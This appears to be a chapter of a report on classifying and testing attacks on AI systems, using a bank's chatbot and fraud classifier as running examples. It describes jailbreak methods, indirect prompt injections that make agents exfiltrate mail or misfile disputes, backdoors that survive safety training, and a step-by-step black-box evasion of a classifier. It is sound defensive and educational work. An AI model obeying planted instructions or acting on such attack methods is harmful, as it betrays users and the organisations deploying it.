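Before each reply, the bank's software joins the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), any retrieved documents, the conversation so far and the customer's latest message into a single sequence of text. In the notation used for the fraud classifier, the model computes f(s + d + u; θ), where s is the system prompt, d a document, u the customer's words, and + means joining end to end. Labels can mark where each part begins, but the same parameters process all of it. Whether the model treats a sentence in d as material to summarise or as an order depends on what it learned in training, not on a rule in the code.

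Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses in language-model applications to this shared channel, and compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases. If a programmer carelessly inserts the text from a web form into a SQL command, a visitor can type SQL instead of a name and the database will run it. In both cases, software joins untrusted text to trusted text, and the model or database interprets the result as a whole.

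Comparing prompt injection to SQL injection helps more in explaining the cause than in finding a fix. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's data separately, so that the database never reads the data as a command. SQL's formal grammar makes that separation possible. A chatbot has to read a document's words to summarise them, and nothing in English grammar reliably distinguishes an order to the chatbot from a sentence that contains an order. Developers have tried tagging untrusted text, filtering instructions out of it, and training models to rank their sources by trust. As of March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues judged that these mitigations did not fully protect against every technique.

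### Direct prompting attacks

In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's primary user and acts by querying it. This category includes jailbreaks and direct prompt injection, a narrower term for cases in which the user's instructions are combined with more trusted ones, such as those in the system prompt, and override them. The attacker may want to obtain restricted output or private information, or to make an agent misuse its tools.

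Researchers find such inputs in three main ways. Optimisation-based attacks resemble evasion attacks on predictive systems. The attacker defines a score for how close the model is to complying, and an algorithm searches for added text that raises it. Because text comes in separate tokens, the algorithm swaps tokens instead of changing each feature by a small ε, as it could with an image. It chooses the swaps using gradients if it has white-box access, or a substitute model or random search if it does not. Some of the resulting text works with many requests and on models other than the one used to develop it. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on a model with published parameters and try it on a commercial one that offers only query access.

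Manual attacks rely on a person's understanding of how developers train models. Some exploit competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests, and the attacker frames a request, for example as role-play, so that following the instructions conflicts with refusing. Others exploit mismatched generalisation by putting the request in a form, such as a less common language, that the model learned in pre-training but that its safety training did not cover.

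Automated attacks use the same arrangement of attacking model, target and judge as automated tests. The attacker needs only query access to all three and can also use the judge's scores to train the attacking model. Vassilev and colleagues reported in their first edition that such methods could produce a jailbreak with only dozens of queries. These groups also overlap. Crescendo, which begins with harmless-looking messages and escalates over several turns, started as a manual attack before researchers automated it with another language model.

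Who is harmed depends on what the user obtains. A jailbreak gives the user what they wanted, and any harm falls on other people or on the owner's reputation. Extracting the system prompt may expose the owner's commercial secret. In one study that Vassilev and colleagues cite, a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts for certain pairs of models and datasets. Another attack used only queries to recover the internal dimensions of commercial language models and one layer of their parameters.

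Users can also extract training data, which may harm people who have never used the system. Some models have revealed email addresses at rates above 8%, although they sometimes attached an address to the wrong person. These attacks work better when the attacker already knows part of the record. Researchers recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles by supplying one sentence and letting the model continue from its own output.

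### Indirect prompt injection

Here the attacker is a third party with resource control, and the primary user is often the victim. The user may only have asked for a summary of a web page.

Planted instructions can reduce availability by telling the model to carry out a long task before answering or forbidding it to use its search tool. They can violate integrity by making it summarise a source wrongly, hide other sources or recommend a fraudulent product. Researchers got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. Planted instructions can also compromise privacy by making the model send the user's data to an address the attacker controls. In one demonstration, a chatbot persuaded the user to reveal their name and then leaked it.

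Most of these examples come from a single study by Greshake and colleagues, and both editions of the taxonomy draw heavily on it. The examples show that the attacks are possible, but not how often criminals use them. Later research focused on making the planted text work more reliably. In one method, called Phantom, a single poisoned document in a retrieval collection can serve several of the attacker's objectives. Attackers can also hide instructions in parts of a page that people do not see, so a user who checks the page may find nothing wrong.

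An injection can also spread like a computer worm. If an assistant reads and sends email, a malicious message could instruct it to send similar messages to everyone in the user's address book, and the recipients' assistants could then do the same.

### Supply-chain attacks

Several organisations often share the work of building a generative system. One collects the data, another trains a general-purpose model, and a third, such as a bank, adapts it. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker compromises an earlier stage than the one where the damage occurs, and a single compromised model can affect many applications.

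The scale of pre-training makes data poisoning a particular worry. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of text, far more than people could check. The first edition cited research that caused targeted failures by poisoning 0.001% of a web-scale dataset. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker can buy domains on that list and replace their content. Publishers can include a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of each page, so anyone who downloads the page can tell whether it has changed. This does not help with pages that were already malicious when the publisher listed them.

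Attackers can also poison fine-tuning data. If a developer collects ratings from many people, some of them can submit dishonest ones, and researchers have used this method to plant a phrase that acts as a jailbreak for any request. In model poisoning, the attacker supplies a finished model that contains a backdoor. Some backdoors have survived both the customer's own fine-tuning and additional safety training, so a bank cannot assume that adapting a model will remove them.

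| Class | Attacker | Access | Who is usually harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | The primary user | Query access | The owner, people whose data leaks, or people whom the output harms |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party | Resource control | The primary user |
| Data poisoning | Someone who can add or alter training data | Training data control | Organisations that use the model, and their users |
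| Model poisoning | Someone who supplies or alters a model | Model control | Organisations that use the model, and their users |
| Fine-tuning circumvention | Anyone able to fine-tune the model | Model control | People whom the output harms |

### When the target is an agent

An agent runs in a loop. The software sends the model a task and a description of the available tools. The model returns text, which may name a tool and the values to give it. If it does, the software runs the tool with those values, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again.

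An agent's model produces only text, which the surrounding software turns into actions. If a planted instruction makes an ordinary chatbot give a false answer, the user can still doubt it, but an agent's software may act on the output before anyone reads it. An agent also gives attackers more openings, because it reads each web page or file that its tools return, and an outsider may have written it.

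Suppose a dishonest merchant sends one of the bank's customers an invoice that contains hidden instructions. The customer uploads it to dispute the charge. If the instructions work, the model names the dispute tool but supplies the number of a different payment, and the software opens a dispute with the wrong merchant. The bank's server receives a correctly formed request from a logged-in customer, so its ordinary access controls would not block it. Without the dispute tool, the same injection could only have produced a misleading reply.

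Vassilev and colleagues advise designers to assume that a model exposed to malicious people will produce malicious output. A designer can give separate models different permissions, or let a model access untrusted sources only through narrow, well-defined interfaces. The bank could show the payment's details on a screen that the model cannot alter and ask the customer to confirm them. This would not prevent the injection, but it would give the customer a chance to stop the wrong dispute. In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues described security research on agents as being in its early stages.

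### Four cases at the boundaries

If text planted in a web page makes an assistant forward its user's mail, the attacker is whoever planted the text, the access is resource control, and the victim is the user. The attack is therefore an indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) with a privacy goal. The index has a separate entry, "compromising connected resources" (NISTAML.039), for leaks from systems that the model can reach, so one incident can receive two identifiers. It is arguably also an integrity violation, since the user never asked the assistant to forward the mail. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that attacks can combine integrity and privacy violations in this way. None of these labels covers the assistant's permission to send mail without asking, which is probably the easiest part to change.

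When a user obtains restricted text, the classification of the attack depends on why the text was restricted. If the developer trained the model to refuse to write it, the attack is a jailbreak and the goal is misuse enablement. If the text is private information, such as a bank chatbot's system prompt or another customer's balance, the goal is privacy compromise. The user's prompt might be much the same in either case, so a tester also needs to know what the system returned and who was entitled to see it.

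*Someone fine-tunes a model until it stops refusing.* This is also misuse enablement, but through model control, so the attacker doesn't need a clever prompt. Defences that screen prompts may be irrelevant, since the attacker can run a published model on their own computer. The diagram of generative attacks includes fine-tuning circumvention, but the index lists only prompt injection under misuse, so a tester has no specific identifier to cite. Intent matters here too, because ordinary fine-tuning for a new use can also weaken a model's safety training, as Vassilev and colleagues warned in their first edition. If the bank fine-tunes a chatbot on polite customer-service transcripts and it begins to answer requests that it used to refuse, it may look from outside as if someone had attacked it, even though nobody did.

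If a bank's chatbot gives a false answer and no adversary is involved, the incident falls outside the taxonomy, however serious the consequences. If a third party had planted the falsehood in a document the chatbot retrieved, the same answer would be an integrity violation. To classify the incident, an investigator has to find out where the answer came from. That can be difficult, especially if the planted page has since changed, so the bank would benefit from keeping a copy of everything its chatbot retrieves.

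### A class under every goal

The index lists prompt injection (NISTAML.018) under four attacker goals: availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. It lists indirect prompt injection under the first three, though the text of the 2025 edition allows for "at least three" and the diagram shows it under all four. Evasion appears under only one goal in the predictive half, so a reader can infer the attacker's goal from the name, whereas an attack labeled "prompt injection" could have any of the four.

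The report also uses its terms inconsistently. The glossary defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party, which covers both direct and indirect forms. But the section numbered NISTAML.018 is about direct prompting, which includes attacks that need no system prompt. The glossary also defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack, while the chapter on indirect injection lists jailbreaking among its techniques.

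A broad class can still be useful if its members share a cause, as infections do despite their different effects. Prompt injections share a cause in the single channel, and some defences, such as limiting what an agent may do after reading untrusted text, apply whatever the attacker's goal, so the class seems sound for an engineer choosing defences. It is much less useful for measuring risk, because a count of prompt injections omits nearly everything the bank's managers need to know. The bank's testers might report two, one in which a customer got the chatbot to write a rude poem and another in which an invoice made it reveal an account balance.

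The division between direct and indirect attacks is more informative, because it usually identifies both the attacker and the victim, but it doesn't settle every case. For example, a user could plant instructions on their own website and ask the chatbot to read the page. This attack is indirect under the glossary's definition, because the text arrives through a resource. But the main text says that a third party mounts indirect attacks, and no third party is involved in this one. In such cases too, a test report is clearer if it states who the attacker is and what access they have, as well as the identifier.

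### What changed between editions

Vassilev and colleagues released a first draft for comment in March 2023. The final version dates from January 2024 but is numbered as the 2023 edition. NIST announced that the 2025 edition included an index of attacks and a generative section restructured to reflect recent developments and how businesses use the technology. The 2023 edition already included resource control, the comparison with SQL injection and the fourth goal.

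The most important revision is to that fourth goal. The first edition called it "abuse" and defined it as repurposing a system's intended use for the attacker's own objectives, for example to produce hate speech or malicious code. The 2025 definition requires the attacker to circumvent a technical restriction. A criminal who asked an unrestricted model for a phishing email could have committed an abuse violation under the earlier wording, but the request is not an attack under the later one because it bypasses no restriction. The narrower definition is easier to test, but it makes the classification depend on what the developer chose to restrict. On Cisco's blog, two of the taxonomy's writers still describe misuse in 2025 as repurposing a model's capabilities to create harmful content, which is closer to the old wording.

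Other attacks changed category as a result. Vassilev and colleagues classified injections that spread from one email assistant to another as abuse in the first edition and as integrity attacks in the 2025 edition. "Direct prompt injection" became a subset of direct prompting, and model control replaced source code control. The 2025 edition also dropped a passage on model files that run an attacker's code when opened. Such files are a conventional software problem, so leaving them out fits the taxonomy's scope. But a bank that based its whole checklist on the 2025 attack classes could forget to scan the files it downloads.

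The June 2025 erratum concerns page x, which contains the index entries for attacks on predictive systems and for availability attacks on generative systems. The entries that classify prompt injection under integrity, privacy and misuse are on the next page. The index omits two identifiers, NISTAML.016 and NISTAML.017, that the body of the report uses for availability attacks through indirect prompt injection. An earlier correction, in April 2025, dealt only with author affiliations and alt text for figures.

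NIST (2025) said when it released the 2025 edition that it planned to update the report every year. The publication page lists no later edition, and NIST's January *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) still list the 2025 one. In December 2025, NIST (2025) released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and resisting attacks that use AI. According to the National Law Review, NIST is also developing "control overlays" that adapt its existing catalogue of security controls to AI systems. Both are about managing risk and choosing protections, and neither replaces the taxonomy's brief treatment of agents.

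## How NIST, MITRE and OWASP classify the same attack differently

NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's goal and the access the attack needs. MITRE's ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) arranges them by the steps of an intrusion, and OWASP's lists rank the weaknesses that developers should fix. The three can therefore give the same incident labels that have little in common.

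### ATLAS and the steps of an intrusion

ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft and MITRE released with contributions from 11 other organisations. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) reports a survey of 28 businesses, 25 of which lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Security analysts in particular tended to see the risk as futuristic. Microsoft and MITRE made the matrix for these analysts, so they copied the layout of a catalogue analysts already knew, MITRE's ATT&CK, which describes how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks.

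In both catalogues, a tactic is the attacker's goal at one step, and a technique is a way to achieve it. The tactics are the columns of a matrix that runs roughly from reconnaissance to impact, with techniques listed under each. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts, counts 14 tactics that ATLAS takes from ATT&CK. They carry over because an intruder who steals passwords and moves between servers does much the same whether or not the final target is a model. Two more tactics are specific to AI. "AI Model Access" means gaining access to the model, from sending queries to holding its parameters. "AI Attack Staging" means preparing the attack, for example by training a substitute model.

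ATLAS also contains case studies, each of which lists techniques in sequence. In one, Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that approved requests for cloud resources. The team sent enough queries to build a working copy, found inputs that the copy misjudged, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. NIST's taxonomy classifies these as two attacks with different goals, model extraction (privacy) and evasion (integrity). The case study presents the extraction as preparation for the evasion. Microsoft had also seen this pattern in other attacks, and said that attackers combine such methods with conventional ones like phishing.

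The catalogue has more than tripled its techniques since the ATLAS website opened in 2021:

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 (2.0.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| May 2026 (2026.05) | 16 | 101 | about 70 | 57 |

The first two rows come from the release notes in MITRE (2021) and MITRE's *Updates* (2025). In the third, the tactic and technique counts come from the data file in MITRE (2026) and the other two figures from CyberDefenders. EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), published in August, gives the same numbers of tactics and case studies but 170 techniques, evidently because it includes sub-techniques. Anyone who quotes a count should therefore give the release and say what they counted.

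Much of the recent growth in ATLAS concerns agents. MITRE wrote the September 2025 additions with Zenity, a security company. They include poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration and using its tools to send data out. According to ai-era.pages.dev's *MITRE ATLAS*, two techniques followed in February 2026: publishing a poisoned tool for agents to use, and escaping from an agent's sandbox to the host computer. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a project involving 16 partner organisations, five of them banks, helped to develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly. The October 2026 release of ATT&CK also contains AI-focused techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

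### How much evidence stands behind a technique

A catalogue of 101 techniques is too long to test in full, and some of them have never left the laboratory. In September 2025 MITRE added a field called "technique maturity", with three grades:

- Feasible: researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: a red team exercise or demonstration has shown that it works on a realistic AI-enabled system.
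- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident.

Users can filter the matrix by grade, which helps a small team decide where to start. But the grade reflects the strongest evidence for a technique, not how often attackers use it. One incident is enough for "realized", so a technique that criminals used once has the same grade as one they use every day. A "feasible" technique may be easy to carry out against a particular bank, even if nobody has reported it elsewhere.

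Not every ATLAS case study is a real attack on a real system, although CyberDefenders describes them that way. PromptRiskDB's unofficial copy of the ATLAS data marks one of them, *Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio*, as an exercise. Zenity built a customer-service agent that read an email inbox, modelled the agent on one that the consultancy McKinsey had built, and used prompt injections to extract data through it. The record lists 14 steps and 12 techniques. It is good evidence that the attack works on a realistic system, but it doesn't show whether criminals have tried it.

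### OWASP's lists for developers

OWASP writes mainly for people who build and secure applications. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications, which covers software built on large language models, first appeared in 2023, and OWASP (2026) published the latest edition in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the new order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
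3. Excessive agency (more permissions or independence than the task requires)
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption (of computing resources or money)
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure (leaks of the system prompt and similar text)
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (in the indexes that retrieval systems search)
10. Improper output handling (passing a model's output to other software unchecked)

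The OWASP list mixes attacks (prompt injection), results (misinformation) and design decisions (excessive agency). A single incident can involve all three, which makes the list a poor basis for statistics but does little harm to its purpose of directing developers' attention. The list also doesn't cover the bank's fraud classifier, which isn't a language model.

OWASP's ranking rests mainly on a community vote. For the 2026 edition, OWASP also analysed incidents for the first time. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security vendor Invicti, puts the number of incidents at 7,714 and reports that the vote and the incident data sometimes differed. A risk's position therefore reflects informed opinion more than measured frequency. Incident data alone would not give a reliable frequency either, because people report only the failures they notice.

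OWASP also renumbers its categories between editions. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that the 2026 edition kept all ten categories but reordered eight and renamed one ("system prompt leakage" became "hidden context exposure"). LLM06 was excessive agency in the 2025 edition and is now unbounded consumption. If the bank's old test report lists a problem only as "LLM06", a developer who looks it up in the new edition will fix the wrong problem.

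OWASP (2025) released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with entries numbered ASI01 to ASI10. Some entries, such as "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication", make little sense for a chatbot that only answers questions. The list also introduces a principle of "least agency", which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* summarises as granting an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. In September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced an Agent Control Standard for securing agentic systems.

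None of these lists explains how to run a test. OWASP has a separate red-teaming initiative, which Sotiropoulos includes in a presentation of the project's work. It also has a procedural document, the *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* of January 2025, which covers four areas: the model, its implementation, the surrounding system and behaviour at runtime. A bank that tested only the model would learn how the chatbot's model responds to hostile text, but not whether that text can trigger the dispute tool.

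### The mail-forwarding case under the three schemes

Suppose again that text planted in a web page makes an assistant forward its user's mail to whoever planted it. The definitions give these labels:

| Scheme | Labels | What they record | What they lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), privacy goal; also "compromising connected resources" (NISTAML.039) | The attacker's goal and access | The order of events; the assistant's permission to send mail |
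| MITRE ATLAS | Discovery: learn which tools the agent has (AML.T0084.001). Execution: LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051). Collection: Data from AI Services, through the agent's tools. Exfiltration: Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | The sequence of steps, each with a place to detect or stop it | Which weakness to fix first |
| OWASP, LLM list (2026) | Prompt injection; sensitive information disclosure; excessive agency | The weaknesses to fix | Who attacked, and in what order |
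| OWASP, agentic list | Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) | The loss of control over the agent's task | The route by which the data left |

Two of these assignments need little interpretation. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* lists sending emails as one variant of the technique, and OWASP (2025) classifies hidden prompts that make office assistants leak data under ASI01. The discovery step is optional, since an attacker could guess that an email assistant can send email. Each grade applies to one step, not the whole sequence, and the grades differ. PromptRiskDB grades discovering an agent's tools as "demonstrated", while insidejob's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, another copy of the data, grades the exfiltration as "realized".

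The three schemes' labels depend on different details of the attack. If the planted text made the assistant misreport the page, the attacker's goal in NIST's scheme would change from privacy to integrity, and ATLAS's last two steps would disappear. OWASP's first entry would still be prompt injection. If the attacker had used a stolen password to plant the text on an internal company page, the ATLAS sequence would gain a step for the use of a valid account, but the other labels would stay the same. If the developer made the user approve every outgoing message, the excessive agency would mostly be gone. The injection could still work on the model, so NIST's class wouldn't change.

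The choice of scheme can affect the fix. ATLAS links techniques to mitigations, and for data collection through an agent's tools, one that PromptRiskDB lists is to give the tools the same access rights as the user or agent that calls them. This would stop one customer's assistant from reading another customer's mail, but it would not help here, because users may read and forward their own mail and the assistant inherits those rights. OWASP's "excessive agency" more directly raises the question of whether the assistant needs to send mail without asking. However, a developer who reads only the OWASP label might remove that permission without checking the logs to find out whose mail has already been sent, as an analyst following the ATLAS sequence would.

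### Does harm without an intruder belong?

The schemes differ most on failures that nobody caused on purpose. Suppose the bank's chatbot, with no one attacking it, wrongly tells a customer that a fee doesn't apply, and also gives worse advice to customers who write in imperfect English. NIST's taxonomy excludes both failures, and ATLAS has no entries for them because it describes what adversaries do. OWASP's LLM list has misinformation in seventh place, which fits the false statement about the fee, but it has no entry for bias and so doesn't cover the unequal advice. OWASP's agentic list ends with "Rogue Agents", which *OWASP Top 10 Agentic* defines as loss of control or emergent unsafe behaviour that takes an agent outside its guardrails or design. Neither this entry nor the one for misinformation requires an attacker.

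When the original matrix came out, MITRE published interviews in which its staff discussed the boundary. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief futurist, called algorithmic bias and deepfakes serious issues but wanted to deal first with the fundamentals of machine-learning safety, security and privacy. Mikel Rodriguez, who directed MITRE's AI centre, argued that red teams should work from real threats, because a team that tries to imagine every possible problem will never make progress.

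Ordinary errors and attacks should also be kept apart because random sampling measures only the first reliably. The bank can estimate how often its chatbot misstates fees by checking a random sample of conversations. If 2% of the sample is wrong, about 2% of similar conversations will be wrong next month. But an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. If one phrasing in a million makes the chatbot reveal an account balance, a sample will almost certainly miss it, and the attacker may still find it and use it every time. A scheme that mixes these failures encourages people to compare numbers that mean different things. The remedies can differ too, because monitoring for intruders won't correct a bias that the model learned in training.

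The argument for including failures that involve no attacker is that they can do the same harm as attacks and many of the same repairs work for both. A customer who loses money because of a false answer has lost it whether or not there was an attacker. A confirmation screen for disputes catches a wrong payment number whether it came from a malicious invoice or the model's own mistake. Also, when an incident first comes to light, nobody may know whether an intruder was involved. If the security team accepts only attacks, someone has to prove there was one before the team will investigate.

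Clancy cited a power industry saying that the most dangerous adversaries of the electric grid are squirrels. He meant that people overstate the risk of attacks through AI, but the saying also applies to this dispute. A power company has to protect its equipment from squirrels, but adding them to a catalogue of hacking techniques wouldn't help it do so.

The answer seems to depend on what a scheme classifies. ATLAS classifies the steps an adversary takes, so including failures that have no adversary would confuse the catalogue. OWASP classifies weaknesses, and excessive agency is the same weakness no matter who or what triggers it. Both boundaries are reasonable. An organisation runs a risk, however, if it treats one scheme as a list of everything that can go wrong. The bank could test its chatbot against every technique in ATLAS without comparing the advice it gives to different groups of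 customers, so someone outside the security team needs to make that comparison.

### Shared labels and the checkbox objection

According to CyberDefenders, accounts of attacks on machine learning before ATLAS were scattered across academic papers, company blogs and conference talks, each with its own vocabulary. An ATLAS identifier, like a NIST one, lets the bank and its chatbot's supplier refer to the same behaviour. Software can use the labels too, because MITRE publishes ATLAS as a data file. ecosyste.ms' *mitre-atlas/atlas-data* records that it is also available in STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat information. The 2026 OWASP list maps its risks to NIST and ATLAS, so a developer who starts from one scheme can find the matching entries in the others.

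Mapping can also expose gaps in documented defences. MITRE's D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive techniques, has no artifacts defined for exfiltration through an agent's tools and invites readers to contribute some. PromptRiskDB links no mitigation to the discovery of an agent's tools. These gaps don't prove that no defence exists, but they are easy to find because each technique has a fixed name.

The objection is that teams will start to test for the sake of the labels. Suppose one team runs a single test for each of 80 ATLAS techniques, and another runs 500 varied tests on the three techniques most relevant to the bank's chatbot. On a coverage chart, the first team scores 79% (80 of 101) and the second 3%. The second team probably knows more about whether the chatbot is safe to release, because one failed attempt at prompt injection shows very little. A different wording might have worked,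 or even the same wording on a second try.

Coverage also changes when MITRE adds techniques, even if the system stays the same. If a bank had tested all 66 techniques in the September 2025 release, and MITRE had kept them all, its coverage would have dropped from 100% to 65% by May 2026. A manager who had promised an auditor 90% would then have a reason to order about 25 quick tests to reach that figure.

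Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, takes nearly the opposite view. It has found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise, and it recommends ATLAS as a remedy. This finding is based on experience rather than measurement, but the objection has no better evidence. The two claims are compatible. A list of techniques helps a team decide what to test because it includes attacks the team would not have thought of, but it does harm later if the team treats the share of techniques ticked off as the result.

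A bank can reduce the damage by recording, beside each label, how many attempts the testers made, how much the attempts varied and how many succeeded. Testers also need permission to report a finding that has no label. If a tester files an unfamiliar attack under the nearest existing label, the next team will not know to look for it. ATLAS grows through such unlabelled findings, and outside researchers and companies propose many of its new techniques and case studies.

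## Toolkits for testing predictive models

In addition to a taxonomy of attacks, a tester needs code that carries them out. For predictive systems, most of that code began as researchers' experiments. Between 2016 and 2021, five projects turned it into software that other people could run: CleverHans, Foolbox, IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), TextAttack and Microsoft's Counterfit.

### From experiments to shared libraries

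Early attack code was hard to reuse. *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017) reported that the code for most known attacks was either unavailable or worked with only one machine-learning framework (a library for building models, such as TensorFlow or PyTorch). Two implementations of the same attack could also differ, which made published results hard to compare. If one laboratory's model resisted 90% of attacks and another's resisted 70%, the gap might have come from the models or from how each laboratory had implemented the attacks.

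CleverHans is an early software library for testing models against adversarial examples. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), it is named after a horse whose trainer claimed it could do mathematics. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) describes the library's standard implementations of published attacks and asks researchers to report the version they used, the attacks they ran and the settings. If a bug fix changes any benchmark result, the first digit of the version number goes up, and researchers should compare only results that share that digit.

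A high score on a CleverHans benchmark does not assure researchers that a model is robust, although Papernot and colleagues claim it does. Standard code makes a faulty implementation less likely, but the model may still fail against an attack that the library lacks or one adapted to the model's defence.

In Foolbox, Rauber and colleagues measure robustness by the smallest change that makes a model fail, averaged over many inputs. Since finding the true minimum is almost impossible in practice, they advise running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest change found for each input. If three attacks fool a fraud classifier on one payment with changes of 0.20, 0.14 and 0.11, the tester records 0.11. The true minimum may be lower but can't be higher, so any error makes the model look more robust than it is.

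Text needed different tools because an attacker can't change a word by a small ε. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) found that researchers kept each text attack in its own code repository. In *TextAttack*, they rebuilt 16 of these attacks from four kinds of interchangeable parts. In an attack on a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, a transformation proposes edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym. Constraints reject edits that, for example, break the grammar. A search method decides which edits to try, and a goal function checks whether the label has changed. A researcher with a new idea for one part can reuse the other three.

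### One interface for many models

IBM released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) in 2018. ART uses wrappers, which are short pieces of code that translate standard requests into the commands of each machine learning framework (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*). For example, a bank might use decision trees to detect fraud and a neural network to read scanned cheques. Wrappers let it test both models with standard requests, even though their frameworks use different commands.

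Every wrapped classifier has a function called *predict*, which takes inputs and returns a score for each class. A model with gradients can also return the gradient of its loss, and a decision-tree model can return its trees. Each attack calls only these standard functions, so its code doesn't depend on the framework used to build the model. Every attack likewise has a function called *generate*, which takes ordinary inputs and returns altered ones.

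This design saves a great deal of programming. Version 1.0.0 contained 17 attacks and supported ten frameworks. Writing each attack separately for each framework would have taken up to 170 implementations, but the shared interface needs only 17 attacks and ten sets of wrappers. The actual saving is smaller because some attacks work only on certain models. For instance, the gradient-sign method can't run on a decision tree that has no gradient.

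ART's simplest wrapper needs only a Python function that takes an input and returns a prediction. The function can send the input to a remote service, so testers can attack a model without access to its parameters. Another wrapper estimates gradients from repeated queries, so an attack that normally needs white-box access can run with only black-box access.

The tester still has to describe the model correctly. Pixel values, for example, may run from 0 to 255 or from 0 to 1. An ε of 8 allows only a slight change on the first scale, but on the second it lets the attack replace the whole image. Nicolae and colleagues warn testers to check the range of the data before they choose ε.

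### Counterfit's command line

Microsoft released Counterfit on 3 May 2021 (date inferred from Redmondmag's *Microsoft Releases Open Source 'Counterfit' Tool for Attacking AI Systems*, 2021). Counterfit began as a collection of scripts, each written to attack one model. Microsoft then turned them into a general tool that runs attacks from existing libraries, at first ART and TextAttack.

Counterfit's main contribution was to let security staff test models in a way they already knew. Its commands and terms resemble those of penetration-testing programs such as Metasploit, in which users type commands to choose a target, then choose and launch an attack. Counterfit can also scan several models in succession, with default or random settings, and log each attack so that developers can study the failures. A security team can repeat the same scan after a repair to see whether the model has improved.

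The announcement of the first release mentioned attacks that "evade and steal AI models", but Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management*, published in December 2021, lists only evasion attacks for that release. An update that month added model extraction, model inversion and other inference attacks, as well as ordinary image damage such as blurring.

### A black-box test of the fraud classifier

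Suppose the bank's testers can submit payments to a copy of the fraud classifier and see only whether it blocks them. The classifier is the same linear one as before, with weights (2, −1, 0.5), and the testers start from the same fraudulent payment, (0.2, 0.3, 0.4), which scores 0.3. The testers don't know the weights or the score.

To wrap the target, the testers write a Python function that submits a payment and returns the answer ("block" or "allow") as a number for each class. They pass this function to ART's black-box wrapper, along with the number of features, the number of classes and the permitted range of values.

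Testers without access to a model's gradients or scores need a decision-based attack. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) introduced one that needed significantly fewer queries in the paper's experiments than several earlier attacks of this kind. Counterfit's example runs it against a credit-fraud model.

The testers limit the attack to a total (Euclidean) change of 0.15 and 300 queries per payment. HopSkipJump searches for the smallest change, so they apply the 0.15 limit to its result afterwards. They control the number of queries by choosing how many rounds to run and how many probes to send in each.

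*Back in Black* (2021) describes the algorithm as first adding random noise until the label changes. Suppose this produces (0.1, 0.9, 0.2), which the classifier allows. The algorithm then looks for the boundary between this point and the original payment by repeated halving. The classifier allows the midpoint, (0.15, 0.6, 0.3), but blocks the point halfway from there to the original, (0.175, 0.45, 0.35). Ten halvings find the boundary to within about a thousandth of the starting distance. The crossing is near (0.17, 0.50, 0.33), a distance of 0.213 from the original payment, which is over the limit.

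The algorithm now estimates which way the boundary faces. It sends, say, 100 test payments that differ from the crossing point by tiny random amounts, adds up the changes the classifier allowed and subtracts those it blocked. With enough test payments, the total points in the direction (−2, 1, −0.5), the weights with their signs reversed. The algorithm takes a step in that direction and searches back towards the original payment for a closer crossing. With steps of 0.1 and perfect estimates, the distance falls to 0.162 after one round and 0.142 after two. The smallest possible distance is 0.131.

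The altered payment is about (0.11, 0.40, 0.36) and took roughly 235 queries to find. It is within both limits, so the attack succeeded on this payment. The testers should still resubmit it in the form a real payment would take, because it is almost on the boundary and rounding an amount to the nearest penny could move it back to the blocked side.

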